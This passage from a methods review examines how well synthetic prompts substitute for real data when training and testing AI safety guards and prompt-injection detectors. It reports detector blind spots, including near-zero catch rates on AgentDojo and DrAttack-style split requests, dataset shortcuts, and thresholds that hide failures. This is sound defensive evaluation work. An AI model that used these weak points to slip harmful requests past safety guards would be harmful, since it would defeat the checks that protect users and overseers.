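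They then trained the same kind of rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested all of them on ParaDetox's human-written test sentences. The joint score combines whether the output is free of toxicity, whether it keeps the meaning, and whether it reads fluently. The ranges below cover the five generators:

| Training pairs | Joint score | Toxicity removed | Meaning kept | Fluency | Unique insults in training data | Unique insults left after rewriting |
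|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.481 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 390 | 34 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox | 0.428–0.459 | 0.794–0.868 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.844–0.862 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Synthetic, from SST-2 | 0.322–0.362 | 0.812–0.875 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.764–0.801 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

All ten synthetic sets scored below the human baseline, with ratios to it of 0.89 to 0.95 for the ParaDetox sets and 0.67 to 0.75 for the SST-2 sets. Pletenev and colleagues report a single score for each set and no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much the differences among the ParaDetox sets mean. The drop for SST-2 is too large and consistent to attribute to chance. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the cases that did not end in a tie, and the low end of that range is close to an even split.

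Pletenev and colleagues' figures give little support to their explanation that the loss comes from a lack of variety in the insults. The SST-2 sets contain more unique insults on average than the ParaDetox sets, yet every one of them scores lower. The SST-2 set from the larger Qwen3 model has 386 unique insults, almost as many as the human data, but scores 0.338. Across the ten synthetic sets, those with more unique insults tended to have worse joint scores, with a correlation of about −0.6. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the two sources, and within the ParaDetox sets alone it is close to zero.

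The researchers also see a clear link between more varied training data and fewer unique insults left in the trained model's output, but it doesn't hold among the synthetic sets. The human set has the most unique insults and leaves the fewest in the output. Among the synthetic sets, the correlation is only about 0.1, and more varied sets tend to leave slightly more insults, not fewer. The set with the fewest unique insults, 293, left 37 in the output, while one with 363 left 49.

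A count of unique insults doesn't show how often each one appears, and Pletenev and colleagues point out that the models overuse one insult. This is true of the larger Qwen3 model, whose most common insult makes up 56% of all uses of its top five, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% for the smaller Llama 3 model. If overuse were the main problem, Llama's data should train the better model, but Qwen's data did better with both sources.

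The parts of the joint score suggest a different cause for the large drop. Models trained on the SST-2 sets removed toxicity about as well as those trained on the ParaDetox sets, but their scores fell most on preserving meaning and somewhat on fluency. Pletenev and colleagues note that adding abuse to an already negative review often changes its meaning. A model trained on such mismatched pairs will learn to change the meaning too. The film reviews may also differ too much from the test sentences in subject and style, in which case human-written abuse based on the same reviews would have done badly as well. The study did not test this, so its results cannot separate the effect of the generators from that of the source text.

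Limited variety remains a reasonable explanation for the smaller loss on ParaDetox, where the models kept the meaning and did worse mostly at removing toxicity. Researchers could test this by thinning out the human data until it had the same range and frequency of insults as a synthetic set, then training on it again. If the score barely changed, something else would be the cause. A TSTR score measures how much performance is lost by training on synthetic data, but explaining the loss takes further experiments like this one.

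### Results that look better, and how far to trust them

A classifier or simulator can improve steadily on synthetic data without getting better at handling real people. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained two copies of a model to reply to online posts as people would, one on 10,000 synthetic replies and the other on about 10,000 real ones. They rewarded each copy for producing text similar to the replies in its own dataset. The reward rose steadily for the copy trained on synthetic replies but hardly moved for the one trained on real replies.

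Each curve shows progress on the same kind of data the model was training on, so this was not a TSTR test. The result still shows why the test has to use real data, because the synthetic curve alone would have suggested that the training was working. Wu and Khatua also measured how well Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset, could predict the replies. Replies written by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen3-8B's own output, while human replies were less predictable and varied much more. If the same is true of attack prompts, a test set written by a second language model would not be much of a check on the first. Wu and Khatua do not rule out synthetic data, and suggest that a small amount of real data might help steer the generator.

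*ToxiLab* (2024) offers some support for that suggestion. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral, an open model, on human-labelled examples of hateful, violent and sexual text, then used it to write training data for a small classifier. They tested the classifier on 2,500 human-labelled items for each type of content and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With data from the fine-tuned Mistral instead of the original, F1 rose from 0.534 to 0.835 on sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 on hate speech.

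The fine-tuning data did not cover self-harm or political figures. F1 fell slightly on self-harm, from 0.560 to 0.541, and rose on political figures, from 0.906 to 0.929. So the gains did not always carry over to new subjects, which is a concern for anyone generating prompts for a risk too new to have real examples.

It is also unclear how close these scores come to what human data would achieve. The "baseline" in *ToxiLab* is a classifier trained on text from GPT-4, so the study has no TRTR score. Its published algorithm adds the generated text to human-labelled data before training the classifier, so real examples may account for part of the result. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning a generator on real examples can make its output more useful, but not that the output can replace human data.

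Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, do have a real baseline. They kept half of the training data in each of four hate-speech datasets and filled the other half with synthetic text from various generators, averaging over five runs. With BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier, the average F1 on hate speech across the four datasets was:

| Second half of the training data | Average F1 on hate speech |
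|---|---|
| Left out | 44.0 |
| Real text | 46.4 |
| Their own generator, ToxiGAN | 46.7 |
| Real text translated into German and back | 45.6 |
| Text written by GPT-4.1 | 42.7 |

In this design, training on half the real data alone gives 95% of the score from training on all of it, so a ratio of 0.95 would mean that the synthetic text had added nothing. Adding text from GPT-4.1 gave worse results than leaving the second half out, and on one dataset it reduced F1 from 34.6 to 26.0. Li, Fillies and Paschke suspect that safety training makes such models write abuse that is too mild. On a collection of tweets, however, training on text from GPT-4o gave a score of 72.6, compared with 69.7 for real text, so TRTR is not always an upper limit. Evaluators who mix real and synthetic data should report the score without synthetic data alongside the two scores in the ratio.

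The choice of real test data can matter as much as the choice of generator. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a hate-speech detector on 67,000 synthetic examples and reached an average F1 of 77.5% across four outside benchmarks. A language model wrote the text in one of the four, so the average only partly reflects performance on human writing. In their tests, an existing detector, Llama Guard 3, scored 85.3% on the machine-written benchmark and 55.5% on a human-written one.

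The same thing happens with attack prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a detector that looks for signs of prompt injection in a model's internal activity. Its developers had set it up using GPT-4-generated data. The detector's average AUROC was 0.97 on a set of single-turn prompts but 0.57, little better than guessing, on AgentDojo, a test of models that carry out tasks with tools. An evaluator with only the first test set would have concluded that the synthetic data was excellent. Holding out one whole source at a time is a harder test than randomly splitting a single collection.

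### Why a good TSTR score does not validate a measurement

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong when an evaluator uses one synthetic set for two purposes. Of the real attacks on a chatbot, 90% belong to family A and 10% to family B, but the generator has collapsed and writes only family A attacks. The evaluator trains one guard on the synthetic attacks and another on real ones, and also uses the synthetic attacks to estimate how often the chatbot responds unsafely.

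| | Family A (90% of attacks) | Family B (10% of attacks) | All real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the guard trained on synthetic prompts | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Caught by the guard trained on real prompts | 95% | 90% | 94.5% |
| Unsafe responses from the target model | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |

TSTR is 89.5% and TRTR is 94.5%, a ratio of 0.95 that many evaluators would accept. TRTS looks even better. The guard trained on real prompts catches 95% of the synthetic attacks, slightly more than its rate on real attacks, because the synthetic set lacks the harder family of attacks.

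Now the evaluator runs the synthetic prompts on the target model. They are all from family A, so the measured failure rate is 1%. The true rate is

$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 30\% = 3.9\%.$$

The synthetic set understates the failure rate by a factor of almost four, even though it passed the TSTR check. Family B accounts for 3.0 of the 3.9 percentage points, and the evaluator has no prompts from that family to reweight.

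The two results differ because a classifier can generalise. The guard trained on family A still catches 40% of family B, perhaps because both families contain requests for the same harmful things, made in different ways. But an average over family A contains no information about how the target model responds to family B, however many prompts the evaluator generates.

Ravuri and Vinyals also point out that a classifier can learn $p(y\mid x)$ well from data in which the inputs appear in the wrong proportions. Here, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a prompt $x$ has the label $y$, such as "harmful". A failure rate, however, depends on the proportions of the prompts. Ravuri and Vinyals give the example of a generator that produces perfect samples part of the time and noise the rest. A classifier trained on its output could still do well on real data. But if half the prompts in a safety test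 were gibberish that never drew an unsafe response, a true failure rate of 3.9% would be measured as 1.95%.

Even as a check on training data, a ratio of 0.95 can be misleadingly reassuring. In the invented case, the guard trained on synthetic prompts misses almost twice as many attacks as the other guard (10.5% versus 5.5%). Suppose also that, within each family, the attacks a guard misses are as likely as the rest to work on the target model. Then about 1.8% of all attacks would get past the guard trained on synthetic prompts and draw an unsafe response, compared with about 0.35% for the other guard. The difference is fivefold because the synthetic prompts left out the family that the target model handles worst.

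Scoring each family separately would reveal the problem, since the two guards would score 40% and 90% on family B, but only if the test data contained enough family B attacks. A test set of 100 real attacks would have about ten, so the guards' results would differ by only about five prompts. If the evaluator had built the reference sample from flagged conversations and the monitor never flagged family B, both guards would score 95% and the ratio would be 1.

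A good TSTR score is therefore evidence that synthetic prompts are suitable for training a guard against the kinds of attack in the test data. It does not show that the prompts are suitable for measuring how often a target model fails, which an evaluator has to check by comparing the model's failure rates on synthetic and real prompts.

Rashid and colleagues found that failure rates on synthetic and human-written prompts can differ widely. They asked four models for medical advice and counted answers with no warning or disclaimer as failures. One model failed on 31.8% of the human-written questions but only 5.1% of those generated by a language model with generic instructions. It failed on 32.3% of the questions from their own pipeline, which they designed to find failures. The pipeline did not match the human-written prompts as closely on self-harm, where another model failed on 1.9% of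 the human-written prompts and 9.9% of the pipeline's. The human-written questions came from published datasets, so even the failure rates on those questions don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

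## Testing on attack sources the classifier has never seen

A TSTR result depends on which real prompts the evaluator holds out. Evaluators often pool several public datasets, shuffle them, and keep a random part for testing. Every dataset then has prompts in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by learning what each dataset looks like.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 harmless office emails and 10,000 attack emails from a prompt injection contest. A classifier could separate the two by checking for signatures and long reply chains, which the office emails have. It would do almost perfectly on held-out emails from the same pool but miss an attack hidden in an ordinary office email. Deleting duplicates would not help, because the remaining emails from each source would still share a style.

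Developers can build this shortcut into synthetic data. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guards for two applications at JPMorgan on real user queries, which were all harmless, and synthetic queries, which were all attacks. Their pipeline used a second language model to tell real queries from synthetic ones. When they tried to refine that model's instructions automatically, it drifted towards sorting safe queries from harmful ones, which gives the same answers on this data.

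The guards were tested only on real queries. The prompt injection guard reached 95% accuracy, so it had learned more than how to spot machine-written text. The off-topic guard reached 76%. Labeling every query safe would have scored 77% but caught no off-topic questions.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits overstate a classifier's accuracy. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. Fomin merged two of the password datasets for testing, leaving 17, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. Based on the dataset sizes, a classifier given only each prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time if it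 always predicted that dataset's more common label.

The classifiers were linear probes, which score prompts using a language model's internal activity. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get the score.

Fomin tested the probes in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, one splits the pooled prompts into five random parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, one trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection and $D_i$ one dataset in it, the score is

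$$\text{LODO}_i = A(\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i,\; D_i).$$

Fomin's main measure is AUC, also called AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The probe therefore scored a harmless prompt above an attack in about 0.4% of random pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. This gap was 8.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and across four models it ranged from 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

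Using the test files that some datasets provide did not remove the problem, since the AUC on those was 0.997. For the six datasets with such files, Fomin compared accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Only password attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
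| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Only harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little. Large gaps occur both in datasets with a single label and in datasets with more than one. When Enron is left out, many of the emails remaining in the training data come from collections of injection attacks. A probe could therefore learn to treat an email as a sign of an attack, which may explain the drop on Enron.

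The figure of 0.912 has its own weakness, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If some probes give consistently higher scores than others, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own test set well. Pooling cannot fully explain the result, though, because the AUC within BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, was only 0.655.

Detection rates also varied widely around these averages. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but 42.8% of the attacks in HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

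### Why standard remedies did not close the gap

To check whether the datasets were easy to tell apart, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, each ideally with one meaning. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activity, and random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

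Fomin then looked for features that helped the probe only because a particular dataset was in the training data. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.3 without Enron, its retention is at most 0.15. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse. Fomin calls features with retention below 0.5 shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

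A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. For example, a feature that detects instructions in tool output could lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is left out, because few other datasets contain such attacks. Fomin also does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

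Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the probe so that its internal representation would not reveal the source. Their effects on the overall held-out result ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the datasets, though the effect varied by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on the email contest and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that to recognise attacks, the probe needs some of the information that identifies the datasets. For example, the format of a tool's output identifies the dataset but also helps show where an injected instruction begins.

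### Larger gaps in other tests

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released prompt injection detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks on the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those on AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.01 (1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones).

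PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. Liu found none of BIPIA's test attacks among them, so the data would have passed an ordinary check for copied prompts. But the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks and were embedded in the same kinds of document.

Training on similar documents mattered more than training on the same attack wording. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the records of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of inputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The Horizon-Labs detector, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on none of their attacks but had trained on similar tool output.

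A random split can also hide how badly a classifier handles new sources. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) pooled examples from nine public sources and split them at random, then repeated the test with five sources held out. LightGBM, a fast classifier that here relied mainly on word frequencies, caught 96% of attacks in the first test and 26% in the second. Gemma-2B's detection rate fell from 97% to 67%. The held-out sources consist mostly of direct harmful requests, while the training sources contain many elaborate jailbreaks, so the second test changed the kind of attack as well as its origin.

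A third model, Mamba-130M, caught slightly more attacks in the held-out sources than in the random split. This is weak evidence that it generalises, because its training appears to have included the mixture of all nine sources. Gemma-2B also did almost perfectly on the five sources when Majhi and colleagues trained it on that mixture.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a classifier on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. AUC was between 0.89 and 0.99 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but averaged 0.76 across the 12 transfers between datasets. The two best transfers, at 0.98 and 0.97, were between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompts and both contain synthetic attacks built from tactics found in chat logs. Without those two, the average is 0.72.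 The worst transfer, at 0.60, was to BeaverTails, where labels apply to a question and its answer together, so part of that drop comes from a different definition of "harmful".

The mix of test prompts can easily distort these gaps, as an earlier comparison shows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, LlamaGuard-3-8B's from 51.1% to 24.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's from 56.2% to 49.7%.

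About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both. Young's totals allow an estimate of the results on harmful prompts alone. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its gap almost disappears. Qwen3Guard-8B still shows a large gap, catching about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

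The cause is harder to establish. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but also wrote the new prompts with business and research framings that seemed likely to succeed. One asks, on behalf of a supplier, how to get access to a company's vendor database, and a guard that lets this through has not obviously made a mistake.

### Leaving out a family of attacks

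Holding out a source tests whether a classifier handles new formatting and style, but the new source may contain familiar tactics. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out one type of jailbreak at a time. With random splits, their classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. When they left a type out of training, it missed no prompts of that type in two cases, 4% in two others, and 8% when the type was moral arguments for breaking the rules. AUC stayed at 0.99 or higher.

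These losses are small partly because the held-out prompts still resembled the training data in other ways. Nearly all the data came from the forum collection by Shen and colleagues, and three of the five types belong to one broader group. Hawkins and colleagues also assigned many of the type labels with a classifier that was a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a held-out type may have stayed in the training data.

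*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports almost no drop in performance when its detector was tested on an attack method left out of training. Across four methods, each left out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks, with no false alarms. However, all four methods try to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so only the attack method was new in each test.

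In Fomin's tests, the probe was less accurate when its training data included nothing similar to the test set. Its accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when Fomin left out both together.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a test of its classifier on three unfamiliar attack families. At the default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught all 60 attacks with added strings of noise, all 100 encoded in Base64, and none of the 60 from DrAttack, which splits a request into parts. The average over the three families, 67%, obscures the failure on DrAttack. At a threshold of 0.03, the classifier caught every attack, but a lower threshold also flags more harmless prompts.

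### A procedure for synthetic prompts

A guard trained only on synthetic prompts has no real source in its training data to leave out, but the generator may have received examples or descriptions of tactics from one. For each real source $k$, let $R_k$ be its prompts, $R_{-k}$ the prompts from all other real sources, and $S_{-k}$ a synthetic set written without any material from $k$. The evaluator then compares

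$$\text{TSTR}_k=A(S_{-k},R_k)\quad\text{with}\quad\text{TRTR}_k=A(R_{-k},R_k).$$

If a whole attack source is held out for testing, it is unfamiliar to both guards. A random split gives the guard trained on real prompts an advantage unrelated to the quality of the synthetic prompts. Suppose a guard trained on synthetic prompts catches 78% of the attacks from a contest, one trained on other prompts from that contest catches 97%, and one trained on real attacks from elsewhere catches 80%. The first guard catches 0.80 times as many attacks as the second but 0.98 times as many as the third, so most of its shortfall against the second came from the unfamiliar source.

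The full procedure has six steps.

1. Hold out each source in turn, including sources of harmless prompts, and treat datasets that share prompts or a collection method as one source. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a test with harmless prompts worded like attacks, which exposes guards that react to alarming words.

2. Hold out each attack family across all sources, and remove it from the generator's instructions as well. Check that each family contains different requests. The researchers behind *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that one released set of attacks repeated a single request with different endings, so they rebuilt it with 850 distinct requests.

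3. Hold out generators by training on prompts from some language models and testing on prompts from an unrelated one. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) gives a reason to avoid close relatives. Its detectors screened models' responses, not prompts, but AUC was 0.95 between two Qwen models and 0.82 between two unrelated ones. This step supplements the tests on real attacks and can't replace them.

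4. Hold out a period of time by building the training set from attacks collected before a certain date and testing on later ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar test of a guard in live use. Its developers focused on six new threats and set aside the examples used to start each update before drawing the test sets.

5. Choose one threshold without using the held-out prompts, and apply it everywhere. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so choosing a new one for each test would hide much of the problem. *Gate AI* (2026) applies a single threshold across 16 benchmarks, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 1%.

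6. Report every result, with the mean and the worst case, along with the number of prompts behind each.

The last step needs the counts because the worst of many small samples can look bad by chance. If a guard catches 90% of attacks in each of ten families, and the evaluator tests 20 prompts from each, there is about a 36% chance that at least one family shows a catch rate of 75% or lower. A low result on a family with few prompts is a reason to collect more of them before concluding that the guard fails on that family.

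The evaluator should also train a classifier to identify each prompt's source, using the same prompts and treating the synthetic set as one of the sources. If the classifier succeeds, the evaluator should calculate the score a guard would get by giving every prompt its source's more common label, which was 90% for Fomin's collection. If a guard scores only slightly higher than this on a random split, that is little evidence that it can detect attacks. High source-identity accuracy does not prove that a guard uses this shortcut, since sources also contain different attacks, but it means that a random split cannot rule the shortcut out.

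*Gate AI* also trains a guard on shuffled labels. If that guard does better than chance, the test itself has an error. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that use the same vocabulary. These pairs are useful because good results across datasets can still depend on overt wording that the datasets share. In its experiments, removing the most predictive words cut the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so they usually scored harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones.

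None of these steps can measure performance on a family that no source contains. Suppose a guard catches a share $c$ of attacks from the families in the collection, weighted as in real use, and a share $m$ of real attacks belongs to other families. Its true catch rate then lies between

$$(1-m)c \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)c+m.$$

With $c$ at 90% and $m$ at 20%, the range is 72% to 92%, and the evaluator does not know $m$. Results on held-out families suggest where in the range the true value lies, but only if the missing families resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble each other. Attackers who can test prompts against the guard have a strong incentive to look for less similar families, so Liu treats detection rates on fixed benchmarks as upper bounds.

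## Checking whether models score and rank the same on synthetic and real prompts

A synthetic dataset meant for measuring models needs a more direct test than training a classifier on it. The evaluator runs several target models on both the synthetic prompts and the reference sample, scores all the responses with the same judge, and compares the results. The two sets may agree on how the models rank but not on their failure rates, or the reverse. Either kind of agreement may also hold overall but fail within a category of harm.

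### Measures of agreement

Let $r_m$ be the failure rate of model $m$ on the real prompts and $\hat r_m$ its failure rate on the synthetic ones. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which studies whether language models can build benchmarks, uses pairwise accuracy, which here is the share of model pairs that have the same order under $r_m$ and $\hat r_m$. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is twice this share minus one, so a share of 90% gives a $\tau$ of 0.8.

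Many studies report Spearman's rank correlation instead. If $d_m$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two orders and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

For the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues use a multiplicative error,

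$$\max\left(\frac{r_m}{\hat r_m},\frac{\hat r_m}{r_m}\right).$$

If the real rate is 0.5% and the synthetic rate is 2%, or the other way round, the error is a factor of 4. A ratio suits rare failures because a gap of one percentage point is small next to a rate of 30% but large next to a rate of 0.1%. $K$ failures in $N$ responses count as a rate of $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ to avoid dividing by zero, so no failures in 1,000 responses becomes about 0.05%.

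In this invented example, one synthetic set gets the order right and another gets the rates nearly right:

| | Real prompts | Synthetic set 1 | Error | Synthetic set 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20% | 2% | 10× | 0.40% | 2.0× |
| Model B | 0.30% | 3% | 10× | 0.35% | 1.2× |
| Model C | 0.40% | 4% | 10× | 0.30% | 1.3× |
| Model D | 0.50% | 5% | 10× | 0.25% | 2.0× |

Set 1 has a rank correlation of 1, but a developer who refuses to release any model with a failure rate above 1% would reject all four models based on their Set 1 scores, even though they all meet the limit on real prompts. Set 2's failure rates are never off by more than a factor of 2, but they rank the models in exactly the reverse order.

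Chance also affects rankings. If two models have true failure rates of 2% and 3%, a test with 500 prompts will show a tie or the wrong order about one time in six. With only four models, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being entirely correct.

The evaluator can find out how much agreement to expect by splitting the real prompts in half and comparing the models' results on the two halves. If the two model rankings have a correlation of 0.8, a synthetic set the size of one half that also scores 0.8 against a real half matches it as well as more real prompts would. This split-half correlation is a baseline, like TRTR for a guard classifier.

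### Evidence from ordinary benchmarks

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, checked separately whether models' scores and rankings matched on real and synthetic data. They had six language models write test examples for six datasets, then compared how the same models did on the real and synthetic examples. On airline requests written by GPT-4o, the models' rank correlation with the real data was 0.94, but their scores were typically off by about 33 points. The opposite happened on one measure when GPT-4o-mini wrote political texts in which models had to find names. Scores were off by only about 10 points, but the rank correlation was 0.09.

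*YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that generates test questions from documents. Its developers used it to recreate seven subjects of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, and tested eight models on both the original and the new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 1.0 with each model's scores averaged across subjects, but only 0.30 with each of the 56 combinations of subject and model as a separate data point.

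The published scores show that the new questions rank models fairly well within a subject, despite the lower pooled figure. In astronomy, social science, virology and world religions, the rank correlation across the eight models was between 0.81 and 0.93. The pooled figure is low mostly because the new questions changed which subjects were hard. For example, Llama3 70B fell from 92% to 51% on social science, while Qwen1 7B rose from 50% to 68% on anatomy. A synthetic safety set with the same flaw could be used to identify the safer of two models, but not to tell whether a model handles self-harm prompts worse than malware prompts.

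The perfect correlation also involved some luck. When the published subject scores are averaged, Qwen1 72B leads Qwen2.5 7B by only about 0.2 points on the new questions, which is well within sampling error. The models also varied widely in ability, with Llama2 7B averaging 43% and several others close to 70%, so much of the order was easy to get right. Developers often have to choose between models that are much closer in ability.

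Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that even carefully checked synthetic questions can change how models rank. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (understanding negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities). They compared only items that one of the researchers judged valid and on which at least two of three people agreed on the answer.

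| | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier on both tests. On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points and the order stayed the same, so the rank correlation is 1. On CondaQA, GPT-4o gained 14 points and moved from last place to first, while Llama gained less than half a point, and the rank correlation is −0.3. Easier questions can therefore change the ranking when some models benefit much more than others.

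Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Some of the reordering could be chance, because they compared only five models on fairly small tests. On a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a correct answer for all four versions of a passage, Llama ranked first on the human-written test and last on the generated one. But judging from the percentages, each test had only about 44 sets of passages, and Llama got 22 right on the human-written test and 16 on the generated one.

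Validity checks would not have revealed the problem. In a separate comparison, 16 language-processing researchers often preferred the generated items because those items followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items may lack the variety and creativity of human writing. An evaluator who only checks that each attack prompt fits its policy category could miss the same lack of variety and creativity.

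### When rankings hold and when they fail

Whether synthetic and real prompts produce the same scores and rankings depends partly on what the evaluator is comparing. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and use a language model to write an answer from the results. They used about 100 human-written and 100 synthetic questions for each of four document collections. One experiment varied how many passages the system retrieved, using the same language model throughout. The other compared five language models under the same retrieval settings.

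The synthetic questions ranked the retrieval settings well by most measures. By BLEU, which counts phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, the average $\tau$ was 0.84. The rankings of language models were inconsistent, and on some measures $\tau$ was negative. But the retrieval settings were also easier to rank, because there were only four of them and systems usually did better with more passages. Four settings make six pairs, so putting one pair in the wrong order still leaves $\tau$ at 0.67.

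van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions suited some models better than others because they were more specific than the ones people asked. Changing the retrieval settings does not alter a system's writing style, but changing the language model does. Safety tests usually compare models, so the less successful of these experiments is the closer match. The better result may be more relevant to a developer who is comparing several settings of a filter around one model.

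The choice of generator also affects how closely model rankings match. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared 13 generators on material from 12 question-answering datasets. On multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between model scores on generated and human-written questions ranged from 0.25 for the small Llama-3.2-3B to 0.92 for Llama-4-Maverick. Capable generators could still write poor tests. GPT-4.1-mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%, leaving little difference to measure.

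Attack prompts can have the opposite problem. If a generator states the harmful purpose too plainly, most target models will refuse, and their failure rates will all be near zero. The models' ranking then depends on a handful of responses.

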